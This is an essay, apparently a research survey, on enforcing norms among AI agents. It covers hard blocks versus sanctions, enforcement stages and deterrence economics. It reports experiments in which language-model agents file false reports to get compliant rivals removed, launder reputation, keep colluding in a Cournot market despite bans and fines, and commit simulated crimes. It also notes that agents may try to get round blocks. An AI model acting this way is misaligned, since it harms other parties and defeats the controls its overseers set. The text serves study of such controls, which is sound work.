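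Even a system that controls a machine directly may not control the result. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers buildings where agents for tenants, owners and energy suppliers share the heating. A checking program could refuse any command that its model of the building predicts would make a room too cold. A room could still get too cold, because the model may be wrong or the weather may do something it does not cover. Ghoroghi therefore wants a tested fallback setting to take over after every refusal, and sensors to check what happens after every approval. Checking requests one at a time also raises a problem of fairness if the agents draw on the same spare capacity, since each agent then has a reason to get its request in first.

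### Whether an unbreakable rule is a norm

Some researchers hold that regimentation does away with norms altogether. Their argument has three premises:

1. A norm guides agents that are able either to follow it or to violate it.
2. If no agent can violate a constraint, no agent can choose whether to follow it.
3. A constraint that leaves no such choice works like a law of physics.

Recent definitions support the conclusion that an unbreakable constraint is not a norm. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes norms, which agents can violate, from physical constraints, such as a wall that a car cannot drive through. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how well agents learn a community's rules, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions "rather than by physical constraints".

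Deontic logic gives the argument some support. Under Anderson's definition, an action is obligatory if leaving it undone necessarily involves a violation. If leaving it undone is impossible, the condition holds trivially. Everything unavoidable, including a dropped object's fall, therefore becomes obligatory, but such obligations give an agent no guidance.

The usual reply is that a constraint can implement a norm without being a norm itself. A bank's terms and conditions forbid overdrafts, and software that rejects payments is one way to enforce that rule. If a software fault lets customers withdraw money they do not have, those who knowingly take advantage of it have broken the rule, even though it had seemed unbreakable until then. By contrast, a body that seemed to break the law of conservation of energy would have done nothing wrong, and physicists would have to revise the law. Somebody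 also chose the bank's rule and can be asked to justify or repeal it.

The reply seems right, and the original argument still holds for locks and governors. The reply also explains why Bench-Capon can study a norm by deleting arrows from a diagram. The smaller diagram shows what would happen if everyone complied, whether or not anyone builds the locks.

### Emergencies, bad rules and irreparable harm

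Suppose the westbound train is stuck in the tunnel, and its passengers can get out only if the eastbound train creeps in to collect them. Bench-Capon considers this a good reason to break the norm, but locked brakes would prevent the rescue. King makes the same objection with a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Derakhshan and colleagues imagine a landslip blocking the left side of a British road, where waiting for someone to clear it would be absurd if drivers could pass carefully on the right.

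No designer can write in every exception beforehand, so the alternative is to let someone, such as a dispatcher, release the brakes. Only the dispatcher can then break the rule.

Rules can also conflict. Derakhshan and colleagues give this as a key reason for letting agents violate norms, since a designer may not know in every situation which norm should give way. Regimentation makes conflicts worse. If one lock prevents a train from idling in the tunnel and another prevents it from leaving while the track ahead is blocked, the train has no available action. An agent that could break either rule could at least choose the less harmful violation. Noriega accepts that strict electronic institutions suit auctions better than hospitals, where doctors need to be able to depart from a protocol in unusual cases, or public procurement, where officials sometimes have to use discretion.

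Another argument, from autonomy, comes from Derakhshan and colleagues, who think that a rational agent must be allowed to violate norms and associate obsessive adherence to them with "unthinking petty officials". A purchasing program's principal has an interest in being free, though the program itself may not. A buyer whose plans change may prefer losing a deposit to taking delivery of 200 air filters, and a market that made cancellation impossible would remove that choice.

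The argument for making rules impossible to break is that sanctions cannot repair some harms. A fine does not bring back passengers killed in a train crash, and once an accounting department has read a patient's health history, no penalty can restore the patient's privacy. Software agents add to the danger because they can repeat a violation thousands of times before anyone responds.

Ghoroghi proposes a test for which rules should be hard to amend. A rule should be entrenched if the worst harm to other people from leaving it open to change is greater than the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The same comparison can also help a designer choose between a block and a sanction. It favours locking the trains' brakes, with a dispatcher able to release them, because a crash is worse than a delayed rescue. It favours leaving late payment possible, because interest can make up for most of the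 loss.

### Code as law and perfect enforcement

Lawyers have debated unbreakable rules mostly as a question about power over people. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that a programmer creates universes and is their only lawgiver. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in 1999 with the phrase "code is law". He argued that software regulates behaviour alongside legislation, social norms and prices, often without the public debate that a statute would get. In one of his examples, the internet provider AOL limited its chat rooms to 23 people, so its members had nowhere to hold a large meeting about the company's policies. An electronic institution that lets through only scripted messages can have the same effect, because buyers cannot use the market to object to the script.

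Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, calls this kind of control technological management. It shifts the question from what people ought to do to what they can do. Brownsword worries that people who cannot do wrong also lose the chance to do right for the right reasons. This concern is weaker for a program that merely carries out instructions than for the people whose choices the system restricts.

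Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, is open to building legal requirements into technology, but wants "legal protection by design", in which the people affected can contest both the rule and its application. Hildebrandt's research project, COHUBICOL, places attempts to write rules as code on a spectrum from "text-driven legality" to "code-driven legalism", and finds more concerns for the rule of law closer to the second end. A strict system can still allow challenges. Noriega's *Fencing the Open Fields* describes Compranet, the Mexican federal government's purchasing system, which enforced deadlines automatically and kept bids secret until it awarded the contract. It also kept copies of the documents from every step for use in appeals, and a successful appeal could force the agency to repeat the whole process.

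The phrase "perfect enforcement" comes from Jonathan Zittrain's 2008 book on the future of the internet. Zittrain used it broadly, to include devices that prevent violations, such as a player that will not copy a film. Kolt uses it for a regime in which AI agents detect and penalise even the most minor offences. Kolt warns that this could end civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform, because people who want to challenge a law might be punished before a court had heard them. It could also give great power to the companies or governments that control the enforcing agents.

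Automatic punishment and regimentation threaten protest in different ways. Where every violation brings a penalty, a protester can still sit in a forbidden seat and accept arrest, as people who practise civil disobedience have often been willing to do. The arrest attracts attention and may lead to a court case. If the seat is locked, the protester cannot sit in it, so there is no arrest and no charge to contest. Kolt's objection therefore applies even more strongly to regimentation than to the automatic punishment Kolt describes, at least where the rule might be unjust. It has little force against brakes that keep two trains apart.

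### Hard limits for language-model agents

Bădică and colleagues observe that older multi-agent systems enforced their norms "much like the laws of physics in a simulated world", while agents built on language models rely more on norms stated in words. In 2026, developers were bringing back some rules that agents could not break.

Suppose a principal tells a purchasing agent to spend no more than €300. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction in a prompt makes some courses of action less likely but cannot stop the agent if it proposes one of them anyway. A payment tool that rejects larger amounts can stop it. Every payment has to go through this check, because an agent that is merely expected to consult a checking program can skip it. The check also has to keep a running total, because a limit on each payment alone would let the agent settle a €400 order in two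 payments of €200.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls reliance on prompts a "Pretty Please" policy. It recommends a hard mechanism for precise rules wherever one exists, and accepts less certain methods for vague aims, such as discouraging an agent from flattering its user. On this view, the spending limit belongs in the payment tool, and an instruction to negotiate politely can stay in the prompt.

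Software projects often give coding agents rules, such as running the tests before saving a change, in text files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that models follow such instructions only some of the time, and that a script launched by an agent may break a rule even when the agent means to obey it. ActPlane therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where it can also monitor what scripts do. The paper also criticises existing tools that return "permission denied" without naming the rule or explaining how to comply, because an agent may mistake the block for a fault and try to get round it.

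Some platforms offer both kinds of rule. The one in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) has Intent Guards, which end a forbidden task before the agent starts to plan it, and Playbooks, which add step-by-step guidance to the agent's instructions. A forbidden request will still go ahead if the guards fail to recognise it. Some guards respond to fixed keywords, while others depend on how closely a request resembles a description in ordinary language. If several guards match, a language model chooses between them.

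In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer-service agent's role limits which tools it can use, but the system relies on the model to follow a company policy about which remedy to offer first. The agent retrieved the current policy in 29 of 30 trials, but retrieving the policy does not force the agent to follow it.

Kolt notes that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and suggests that it could be given a higher status. The label "hard" can also mislead, because listing a constraint does not by itself make it impossible to violate. The constitution guides the model's behaviour, and a separate mechanism would have to block the action if that guidance failed.

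Before software can block violations of more of these written rules, the rules have to be translated. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), reliable enforcement needs a rule in a formal language and, typically, a defined list of the actions it covers. Nobody can directly check that the formal version always gives the same answers as the original, because the original is ambiguous. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates the translation, then uses a conventional program to look for errors such as contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a language model to judge whether the meaning is the same. If that model misreads "reasonable packaging", the system will enforce the wrong meaning every time.

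For rules of that kind, letting agents act and dealing with violations afterwards is often safer. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) puts norms such as "do not post toxic content" in the agents' prompts and lets the agents report one another. The simplest version removes every reported agent, whether or not the report is true.

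## Enforcement: detecting, judging and sanctioning violations

To enforce a norm properly, someone has to find out what an agent did, decide whether it broke the norm, choose a response and carry it out. A platform that removes every reported agent skips most of these stages. Errors can occur at any stage, and different parties can be responsible for different stages.

### Four stages and who carries them out

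In the market for air filters, a buyer who pays late is an easy case. It is harder to judge whether a seller who ships the goods in a thin cardboard box has violated a rule requiring "reasonable packaging".

| Stage | Late payment | Thin cardboard box |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software finds no payment at the deadline | Buyer's agent complains and sends photographs |
| Judgement | Software checks whether the payment service was down | Arbitrator decides whether the box was reasonable |
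| Choice of sanction | Rules fix a surcharge of 5% | Arbitrator chooses a warning, a refund or a suspension |
| Execution | Software adds the surcharge to the bill | Operator carries out the arbitrator's decision |

Software can handle a late payment from start to finish because the operator's records contain everything it needs. A delivered box is harder to judge because the operator cannot see the loading bay where it arrives, and people may disagree about whether it was good enough.

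*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) builds similar stages into agents as separate capabilities. A Detector notices conduct that the norms cover, an Evaluator decides whether it is a violation and which sanction fits, and an Executor applies the sanction. A Controller then checks whether the sanctions are working, and a Legislator revises the norms and sanctions in light of the results. The system also keeps a record of past sanctions, so the Evaluator can treat a first offence differently from a repeated one. A designer can give these capabilities to different agents.

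A central authority can apply one standard to everyone, but it sees only what passes through its system, and Yan and colleagues consider it impractical when the system is very large and widely distributed. Appointed police agents can watch more places, but somebody has to pay and supervise them. Agents can also police themselves, but a violator has the most evidence of its own violation and the least reason to use it. Peers are often the best witnesses, but they may also gain from the result, so it makes sense to let them report violations and have someone else judge the reports.

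### Norms addressed to enforcers

The rule "Late buyers owe 5% more" doesn't specify who has to collect the money. For the Austrian legal philosopher Kelsen (2015), in *General Theory of Law and State*, first published in 1945, it would therefore lack the distinctive part of a legal norm. Morality simply requires people not to kill, whereas the law forbids murder by providing that if one person commits it, another person, designated by the legal order, shall apply a certain measure of coercion to the murderer. On this view, a legal norm directs an official to act, in this case to charge buyers who pay late. The buyer's duty to pay on time is implicit in that direction because paying on time avoids the charge.

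Kelsen noticed that a sanction looks much like a wrong. A fine and a theft both take people's money against their will, but the legal order authorises the official who imposes the fine to act on behalf of the community. Software needs the same distinction, because a withdrawal by the market's enforcer and one by an intruder may look identical in a buyer's account. The buyer can tell them apart if a log links each sanction to a violation and to the norm that authorised the sanction.

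Kelsen also separates a norm's validity from its efficacy. If a thief escapes, the judge cannot punish the theft, but the rule against it remains valid for both the thief and the judge. But Kelsen holds that a norm is valid only if it belongs to a system that is effective on the whole. If nobody in a market paid on time and nobody collected surcharges, the rules in its rulebook would not be valid in this sense.

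Yan and colleagues' programming language can express norms for enforcers. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, the program records that she should be fined. This activates another norm, which gives an agent called Bob two seconds to apply the fine. If Bob fails, the program records that he should be removed from the system. The program only works out which sanctions are due, and some agent or other software has to apply them. Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove Bob, which leaves open the question of who makes enforcers act.

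By this standard, the air-filter market's suspension rule is incomplete. It gives the operator the power, but not the duty, to suspend buyers, so an unpaid seller has no grounds for complaint if the operator does nothing.

Hart objected to treating all laws as directions to officials, because most people use the law to guide their own conduct and never meet a judge. He added that this blurs the difference between a fine and a tax, since both direct an official to collect money from people who do a certain thing. Among artificial agents, a buyer's agent likewise needs a norm for when to pay, and the enforcer needs another for what to do if no payment arrives. If the designer writes only the enforcer's norm, the buyer's agent can reasonably treat the surcharge as the price of two more days' credit.

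### What a sanction can consist of

Sanctions need not be fines. Yan and colleagues apply their approach to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yoghurt, where agents controlling the valves have to estimate how fast each liquid flows. If the bottles contain the wrong amount, the possible responses are to:

- correct the valve agent's estimate, if its record has fallen below a threshold;
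- make it run a cleaning procedure, after three violations in a row;
- lower the reputation of the agent in charge of the filling station;
- stop sending that agent orders, after five violations in a row;
- call a person to repair the station, also after five in a row.

The corrections, cleaning and repairs fix a fault, whereas losing reputation or orders would also give a self-interested agent a reason to do better. Cutting off a station's orders also stops it from spoiling more bottles, whatever the agent's motives.

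Sanctions also differ in what they cost everyone else. The economist Gary Becker argues in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. Imprisonment hurts the prisoner and also uses up guards, buildings and food. Suspending an agent from a market is closer to imprisonment, because the suspended seller loses income, its customers lose a supplier, and nobody receives what they lose. This favours fines as long as the agent's principal can pay them.

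Enforcers can reward compliance instead of punishing violations. Bench-Capon gives the example of a passport office that wants people to apply three months ahead. A $100 fee with a 10% discount for early applications is the same as a $90 fee with a $10 surcharge for late ones. In other cases the choice matters because it determines who supplies the evidence. An enforcer that punishes violations has to find and prove them, but an agent that wants a reward will bring proof of its own compliance. A bonus for sellers that send photographs of their packaging may cost less than inspecting every box.

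### How large a sanction has to be

Becker's essay provides the standard economic account of deterrence. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than that of the best other use of the same time and resources. Criminals, on this account, have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. The expected utility of an offence is

*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

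where *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* measures how much the person values each result. For someone who is neutral about risk, *U* is just the amount of money, and the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If the alternative is to gain nothing, the offence is not worth committing when

*pf* > *Y*

To deter a violation, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size has to exceed the gain. Suppose a seller saves €10 by using a thin box and has a 50% chance of being fined. A fine of €20 leaves the seller with an expected gain of zero, so the fine has to be above €20.

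The required fine is lower if the enforcer also takes back the gain. A survey of the economics of crime on FindLaw describes a version of the model in which only offenders who escape keep their gain, so the condition becomes *pf* > (1 − *p*)*Y*.

| Probability of punishment | Fine needed if the seller keeps the €10 | Fine needed if the enforcer takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than €10 | more than €0 |
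| 50% | more than €20 | more than €10 |
| 10% | more than €100 | more than €90 |
| 1% | more than €1,000 | more than €990 |

The probability *p* depends on every stage of enforcement, although people often call it the probability of detection. Better monitoring does little good if nobody collects the fines. If buyers report 80% of thin boxes, the arbitrator upholds 80% of those reports and the operator collects 80% of the fines, a seller that uses a thin box pays in only 51% of cases.

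Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence too. Let *q* be the probability that the enforcer fines a seller that used a good box. Violating the norm is now worth *Y* − *pf*, while complying costs *qf*, so a risk-neutral seller complies only if

(*p* − *q*)*f* > *Y*

If sellers pay the fine for 50% of thin boxes and 25% of good ones, the fine has to be above €40 instead of €20. If the two probabilities are equal, no fine is large enough, because complying doesn't reduce the risk of being fined.

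Becker argued that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. This is because police and courts are expensive, while a larger fine costs little more to impose than a smaller one. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that governments should catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. Becker suggested that the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with low rates of capture.

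Whether a more likely punishment deters people more than a harsher one depends on their attitude to risk. If they like risk, raising the probability of punishment has more effect than raising its severity by the same percentage, and the reverse holds if they dislike risk. Becker cites early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which probability usually had the larger effect. A software agent may not share either attitude, or may not weigh up sanctions in this way at all.

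Fines have two practical limits, whatever the agent. The first is how much an operator can collect. If the most it can take is a €50 deposit and the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected loss is at most €5, so violations that bring in more than €5 are still profitable. The second is that larger fines make mistaken judgements more damaging. A wrongful fine of €1,000 could put a small seller out of business, whereas one of €20 would be a nuisance.

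### Fines as prices

An operator may not want to stop every violation. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, and described punishment as a kind of price, which only convicted offenders pay. A price should match the harm, while a fine meant to stop an act has to exceed the offender's gain, however small the harm. Suppose that paying two days late is worth €10 to a buyer and costs the seller €3. If the market detects every late payment, a €3 charge that goes to the seller leaves the seller no worse off and the buyer €7 better off. A fine above €10 would stop the late payment and eliminate that benefit. If the market detects only half of late payments, the charge has to rise to €6 and the fine to more than €20.

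Bench-Capon distinguishes three kinds of fine. A library fine can suit both sides, because the library may welcome the income and the reader may be glad to pay to keep a book longer. A parking fine may suit only the authority, which welcomes revenue that motorists resent paying. For the railway with the shared tunnel, no revenue would compensate for a crash, so the fine is there only to stop drivers entering. Bench-Capon doubts that fines do this reliably, because somebody may always think the offence worth the fine. Severe offences therefore tend to bring prison, which costs the enforcer money.

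Whether a fine is a price depends on more than its size. The buyer that paid €420 for the air filters still has a violation on its record, which it would not have if it had bought an extra two days' credit at the market price. Penalties that rise with each repetition also suggest a prohibition, since a business selling extra time would have no reason to charge its regular customers more.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) shows how changing a fine can have a similar effect to changing the rule itself. In its example, autonomous cars use a road ten kilometres long, and the operator wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. The current norm keeps cars below 15 kilometres per hour, with a fine of €10,000. Cars that obey take at least 40 minutes, which is longer than the operator wants. Raising the limit to 20 kilometres per hour would cut the journey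 to 30 minutes. Cutting the fine to €5 would have a similar effect, because more cars would then break the limit.

Lowering the fine works for cars that compare it with the time saved. A car built to treat the limit as binding would still drive at under 15 kilometres per hour and would probably hold up the traffic behind it. With the lower fine, most cars also break the limit, so the record of violations no longer helps to identify dangerous ones. Raising the limit avoids both problems. The example assumes a perfect monitor for every norm, which keeps it simple but removes one of the main difficulties of setting a fine.

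### False reports against competitors

When peers do the detecting, the enforcer's evidence comes from agents that may gain from a rival's punishment. In July 2026, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley published a test of how agents built on language models use this opportunity. Their paper, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used three simulated environments:

- **Social media.** Marketing agents post about products and earn votes from simulated users. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content, among other things.
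- **Chatbots.** Two services answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The norms, adapted from OpenAI's policies, forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.
- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake whose fish stock grows back but collapses if they take too much. The norms, adapted from a United Nations code for fisheries, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

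In each of the three environments, half the agents were compliant and half were bad. The researchers produced some bad agents by telling them to win no matter what, and sometimes also encouraging them to abuse the reporting system. They produced others by training a model on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the environments. Any agent could report another to the platform, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

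When every report led to removal, the agents trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports in the social media and chatbot environments. The platform removed compliant agents there almost as fast as bad ones. In the deterrence condition, *q* was then close to *p*, so even a very severe penalty would have given a calculating agent little reason to comply.

The same agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing environment. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. When agents compete for votes, removing a compliant rival is as useful as removing a violator. On the lake, agents that overfish threaten everyone else's catch, so an accurate report serves the reporter best. This suggests that an operator can trust peer reports more where violations hurt the peers themselves. But this does not always hold, because the agents told to win at all costs also filed false reports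 on the lake and removed most of the fleet within three rounds.

The researchers then compared five mechanisms that all relied on voluntary reports and used removal as the only sanction, so the comparison concerns the judgement stage.

| Mechanism | Response to a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the accused agent |
| Checked | A small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent if the model finds a clear violation |
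| Backfire | As in Checked, but the platform removes the reporter if the model rejects the report |
| RepVote | Each report counts according to the reporter's reputation, and the model examines the accused agent only when the reports against it carry enough weight |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last |

Checked lets a false reporter try again in the next round without penalty. Backfire prevents this, but also punishes honest reporters who make a mistake or whose accurate report the small model wrongly rejects. The two reputation mechanisms respond to a false report by reducing the reporter's influence, and remove the reporter only after accurate reports from others.

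### Scoring the reporters

In the reputation mechanisms, an agent's score depends on *v*, the number of its reports that the checking model has accepted, and *f*, the number that it has rejected. RepVote uses

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *f*)

with α = 2 and β = 1. These starting values act like a small imaginary record of two valid reports and one false one, so a new agent has a score of 2/3. That is also the total weight of reports needed to trigger a check, and a newcomer can therefore trigger one alone.

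The weakness of this formula is that good reports cancel out bad ones cheaply. An agent can report a few obvious violations, build up credit and spend it on accusing an innocent competitor. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. EscRepVote makes it harder by replacing *f* with a penalty that grows:

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

With *k* = 3, the first false report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

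Under RepVote, an agent with four valid reports and two false ones scores (2 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 2) = 6/9, or 0.67. This is the same as a newcomer's score, so the four valid reports have offset the two false ones. Under escalation, the agent scores (2 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 3 + 6) = 6/16, or 0.375. It can no longer trigger a check with one report, and a further report against the same target has to make up the difference. The researchers also analysed an intermediate formula, in which every false report adds a fixed 3 to the denominator.

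| Formula | Score after four valid and two false reports | Valid reports needed to offset two false ones | Valid reports needed to offset ten false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 0.67 | 4 | 20 |
| Fixed penalty of 3 | 0.46 | 12 | 60 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 0.375 | 18 | 330 |

To keep its score at 2/3 or above, an agent can make at most 100 false reports out of 300 under the symmetric formula, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under escalation.

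Under escalation, even an honest agent's score eventually falls towards zero if a constant share of its reports is false, however small that share is. An honest reporter that is wrong 5% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This has little effect in a run of 15 rounds, but in a marketplace that operated for years, reports from the most active honest agents would gradually stop counting. The operator could let old mistakes expire, but this would also partly restore dishonest agents' scores.

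The researchers scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators without removing compliant agents, where a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. They tested four kinds of bad agent in three environments, for a total of 12 settings. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 settings and a close third in the other, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire had the highest score, 6.83, against agents explicitly told to abuse reports in the chatbot environment, because they filed so many false reports that it removed them quickly. It also had the lowest score of all, 0.72, in the same environment against agents trained on bad advice and code. An operator that does not know which kind of bad agent to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

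Escalation did not always help. In the fishing environment with the trained agents, whose reports were mostly accurate anyway, RepVote scored 7.65 and EscRepVote scored 4.47. The simulations divided agents into good and bad, but real agents may comply with some norms and not others. The platform relied on a language model to check reports, and the bad agents did not try to manipulate that model directly, though a more sophisticated attacker might. Because removed agents could do no further harm, the scores show how accurately the platform chose which agents to remove, but not whether the threat of removal improved any agent's conduct.

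### Fining firms that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues did look for a change in conduct in *Institutional AI* (January 2026). They placed language-model agents in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make the same two products. They would compete if both supplied both products, but they could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language-model agents drift into this arrangement without being told to and without exchanging messages.

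The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring them, but there was no penalty for breaking the ban. The third enforced the ban through two separate programs. The Oracle checked the public market data for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating a product, and the Controller applied sanctions according to a published scheme.

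Those sanctions started with a warning. Fines followed, at 35%, 75% and then 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persisted could face suspension, while firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their penalties. The scheme rests on Becker's condition in a slightly different form, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability of being sanctioned, *S* is the expected loss from sanctions and Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from $700 to $900 a round. A 35% fine is $315, which outweighs the extra $200 only if the probability of paying it is at least 63%. A 75% fine is $675, so a probability of 30% is enough. Escalation can therefore make up for an unreliable detector, provided the firm reaches the higher fines.

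The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected from firms that compete.

| | No rule | Rule stated only | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

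The written ban made little difference on average, and its effect varied between models. Pairs of firms running on Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban, with an average grade of 2.40 instead of 3.20, while pairs running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more, at 3.60 instead of 2.93. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six model combinations tested. These were small, fast models from 2025, so the results may not hold for the stronger agents of late 2026.

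The threat of sanctions alone did not deter all collusion. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended firms 12 times. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and on average issued its first sanction around the fifth round. It imposed nearly five fines per run on average, which means that many firms kept colluding, or resumed, after the first fine.

Besides facing fines, firms in the enforced market received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, including a recommendation to spread production across both products. The advice was not entirely new, because the written ban had already forbidden specialisation, but firms that had only the ban never learned whether they were breaking it. A fourth arrangement, with notices but no fines, would have shown how much of the improvement came from information and how much from sanctions.

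The Oracle also relied partly on concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to grade the results. A firm could satisfy both by spreading its production while keeping total output low and prices high. Average total profits fell from about 79,800 without a rule to 66,800 with enforcement. This is some evidence of real competition, though fines may explain part of the drop.

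Judgement would be the hardest stage for this system. The Oracle infers a probable violation from the structure of the market, and no judge hears the firm's explanation before the Controller acts. Competition law usually targets agreements between firms, but two firms can end up specialising without one, for instance because each is better at making a different product. The researchers allowed for such differences when they calculated the competitive level, and they set the Oracle's thresholds high enough to make false alarms unlikely, although this meant missing some early collusion. They were even more cautious about suspension, the heaviest penalty, and the Controller refused 244 requests for it because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

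## What a sanction can do to an artificial agent or its owner

The firms in the simulated Cournot market were language models, and their fines were numbers in the messages they received. Enforcement reduced collusion there, but it is not obvious why losing a simulated $315 should deter a program. Theories that explain law by its sanctions are about people, who have obvious reasons to avoid losing money.

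### Commands and the bad man

The English legal philosopher John Austin gave the classic theory of this kind in 1832. As Kolt summarises it, laws are the commands of a sovereign who is able and willing to punish, and having a legal duty means facing an "evil" for disobeying. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the same arrangement from the viewpoint of someone subject to the law. Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know only what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would, "who cares only for the material consequences".

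Austin's theory presupposes a sovereign that can inflict an evil and a subject that can suffer one. Holmes's bad man must also be able to predict the sanction before acting. Both writers take for granted that whoever breaks the rule will still exist and be recognisable when the punishment arrives. A human body guarantees most of this, because officials can find it and lock it up, and the same memory persists from the offence to the trial. A software agent may not remember the offence or own any property, and it may exist in twenty identical copies.

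O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, compare the bad man to an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much. They also cite David Luban's "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs its collection, and they think some henchmen would be closer to him. Unlike the bad man, who avoids his own punishment, a henchman tries to spare its principal, so a threat can influence it even if it has nothing of its own to lose, as long as it is loyal and an enforcer can reach its principal.

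### Four ways to reach an agent

| How the sanction works | Example in the air-filter market | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| As information in the agent's context | A message reports a €20 fine | The agent reads it, remembers it and has a goal that the fine sets back |
| As a training signal | The developer gives violations a lower reward | Access to the agent's training |
| By removing or restricting the agent | The operator suspends its account | A way to recognise the agent if it returns |
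| Through the principal | The operator fines the company behind the agent | A principal that the operator can find, that can pay and that can control the agent |

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so a fine can affect its next decision only through what it reads. An agent that starts each task with no record of the last one will not know that it was fined. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that for legal incentives to work, little more is needed than that the agent learns of the consequence and that the consequence helps or hinders its goals. The agent does not have to be conscious or respect the law. Agents already change their approach when a tool is missing or a method is slow, and on this account a fine is another obstacle of the same kind.

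A penalty applied in training changes how an agent makes decisions, unlike a threat, which the bad man can weigh and defy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalizing learning agents for the recent steps that led to collusion as well as for their latest action. But a market operator cannot retrain a stranger's buying agent, and even a developer cannot be sure what the agent will learn. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which it may think the bedroom is allowed. A seller's agent might learn to stop using thin boxes, or only to stop sending them to buyers who take photographs.

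Removing an agent works regardless of what it wants. Milder forms of removal include cutting off its tools, shared memory or communication channels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that once someone has verified a breach, each party dealing with the agent should reduce its standing in proportion to the breach, and restore that standing after the agent has put things right. The paper also concedes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

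A fine on the owner penalizes someone who minds losing money and can rewrite the agent's instructions. If no owner can be found, there may still be money to take. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave could manage for a master. Agents would have to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they might cause, and could lose their bank accounts when the money ran out. The fund would compensate victims even if the agent had never considered the risk.

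### An agent that carried on

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested sanctions in a simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). They rebuilt Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which agents running on xAI's Grok had turned violent, and chose a Grok model again because it was a hard case. Ten agents with different character profiles each took a turn every simulated hour, using 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. Four of the tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Most crimes raised the offender's Influence, a score that determined how much the agent earned from work.

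The researchers registered the design of each of their four studies in advance. The first tested prevention. In three runs where software blocked every use of the crime tools, the agents made 87 attempts but committed no crimes. Recording every action with a digital signature, without using the record to stop or punish anyone, made no meaningful difference. In another version, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

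The second study added sanctions. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In one version, reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales clear up the same crime (49% for intimidation). In the other, the signed record proved every accurate report. One agent, called Anchor, committed about nine in ten crimes, so it helps to count the others separately.

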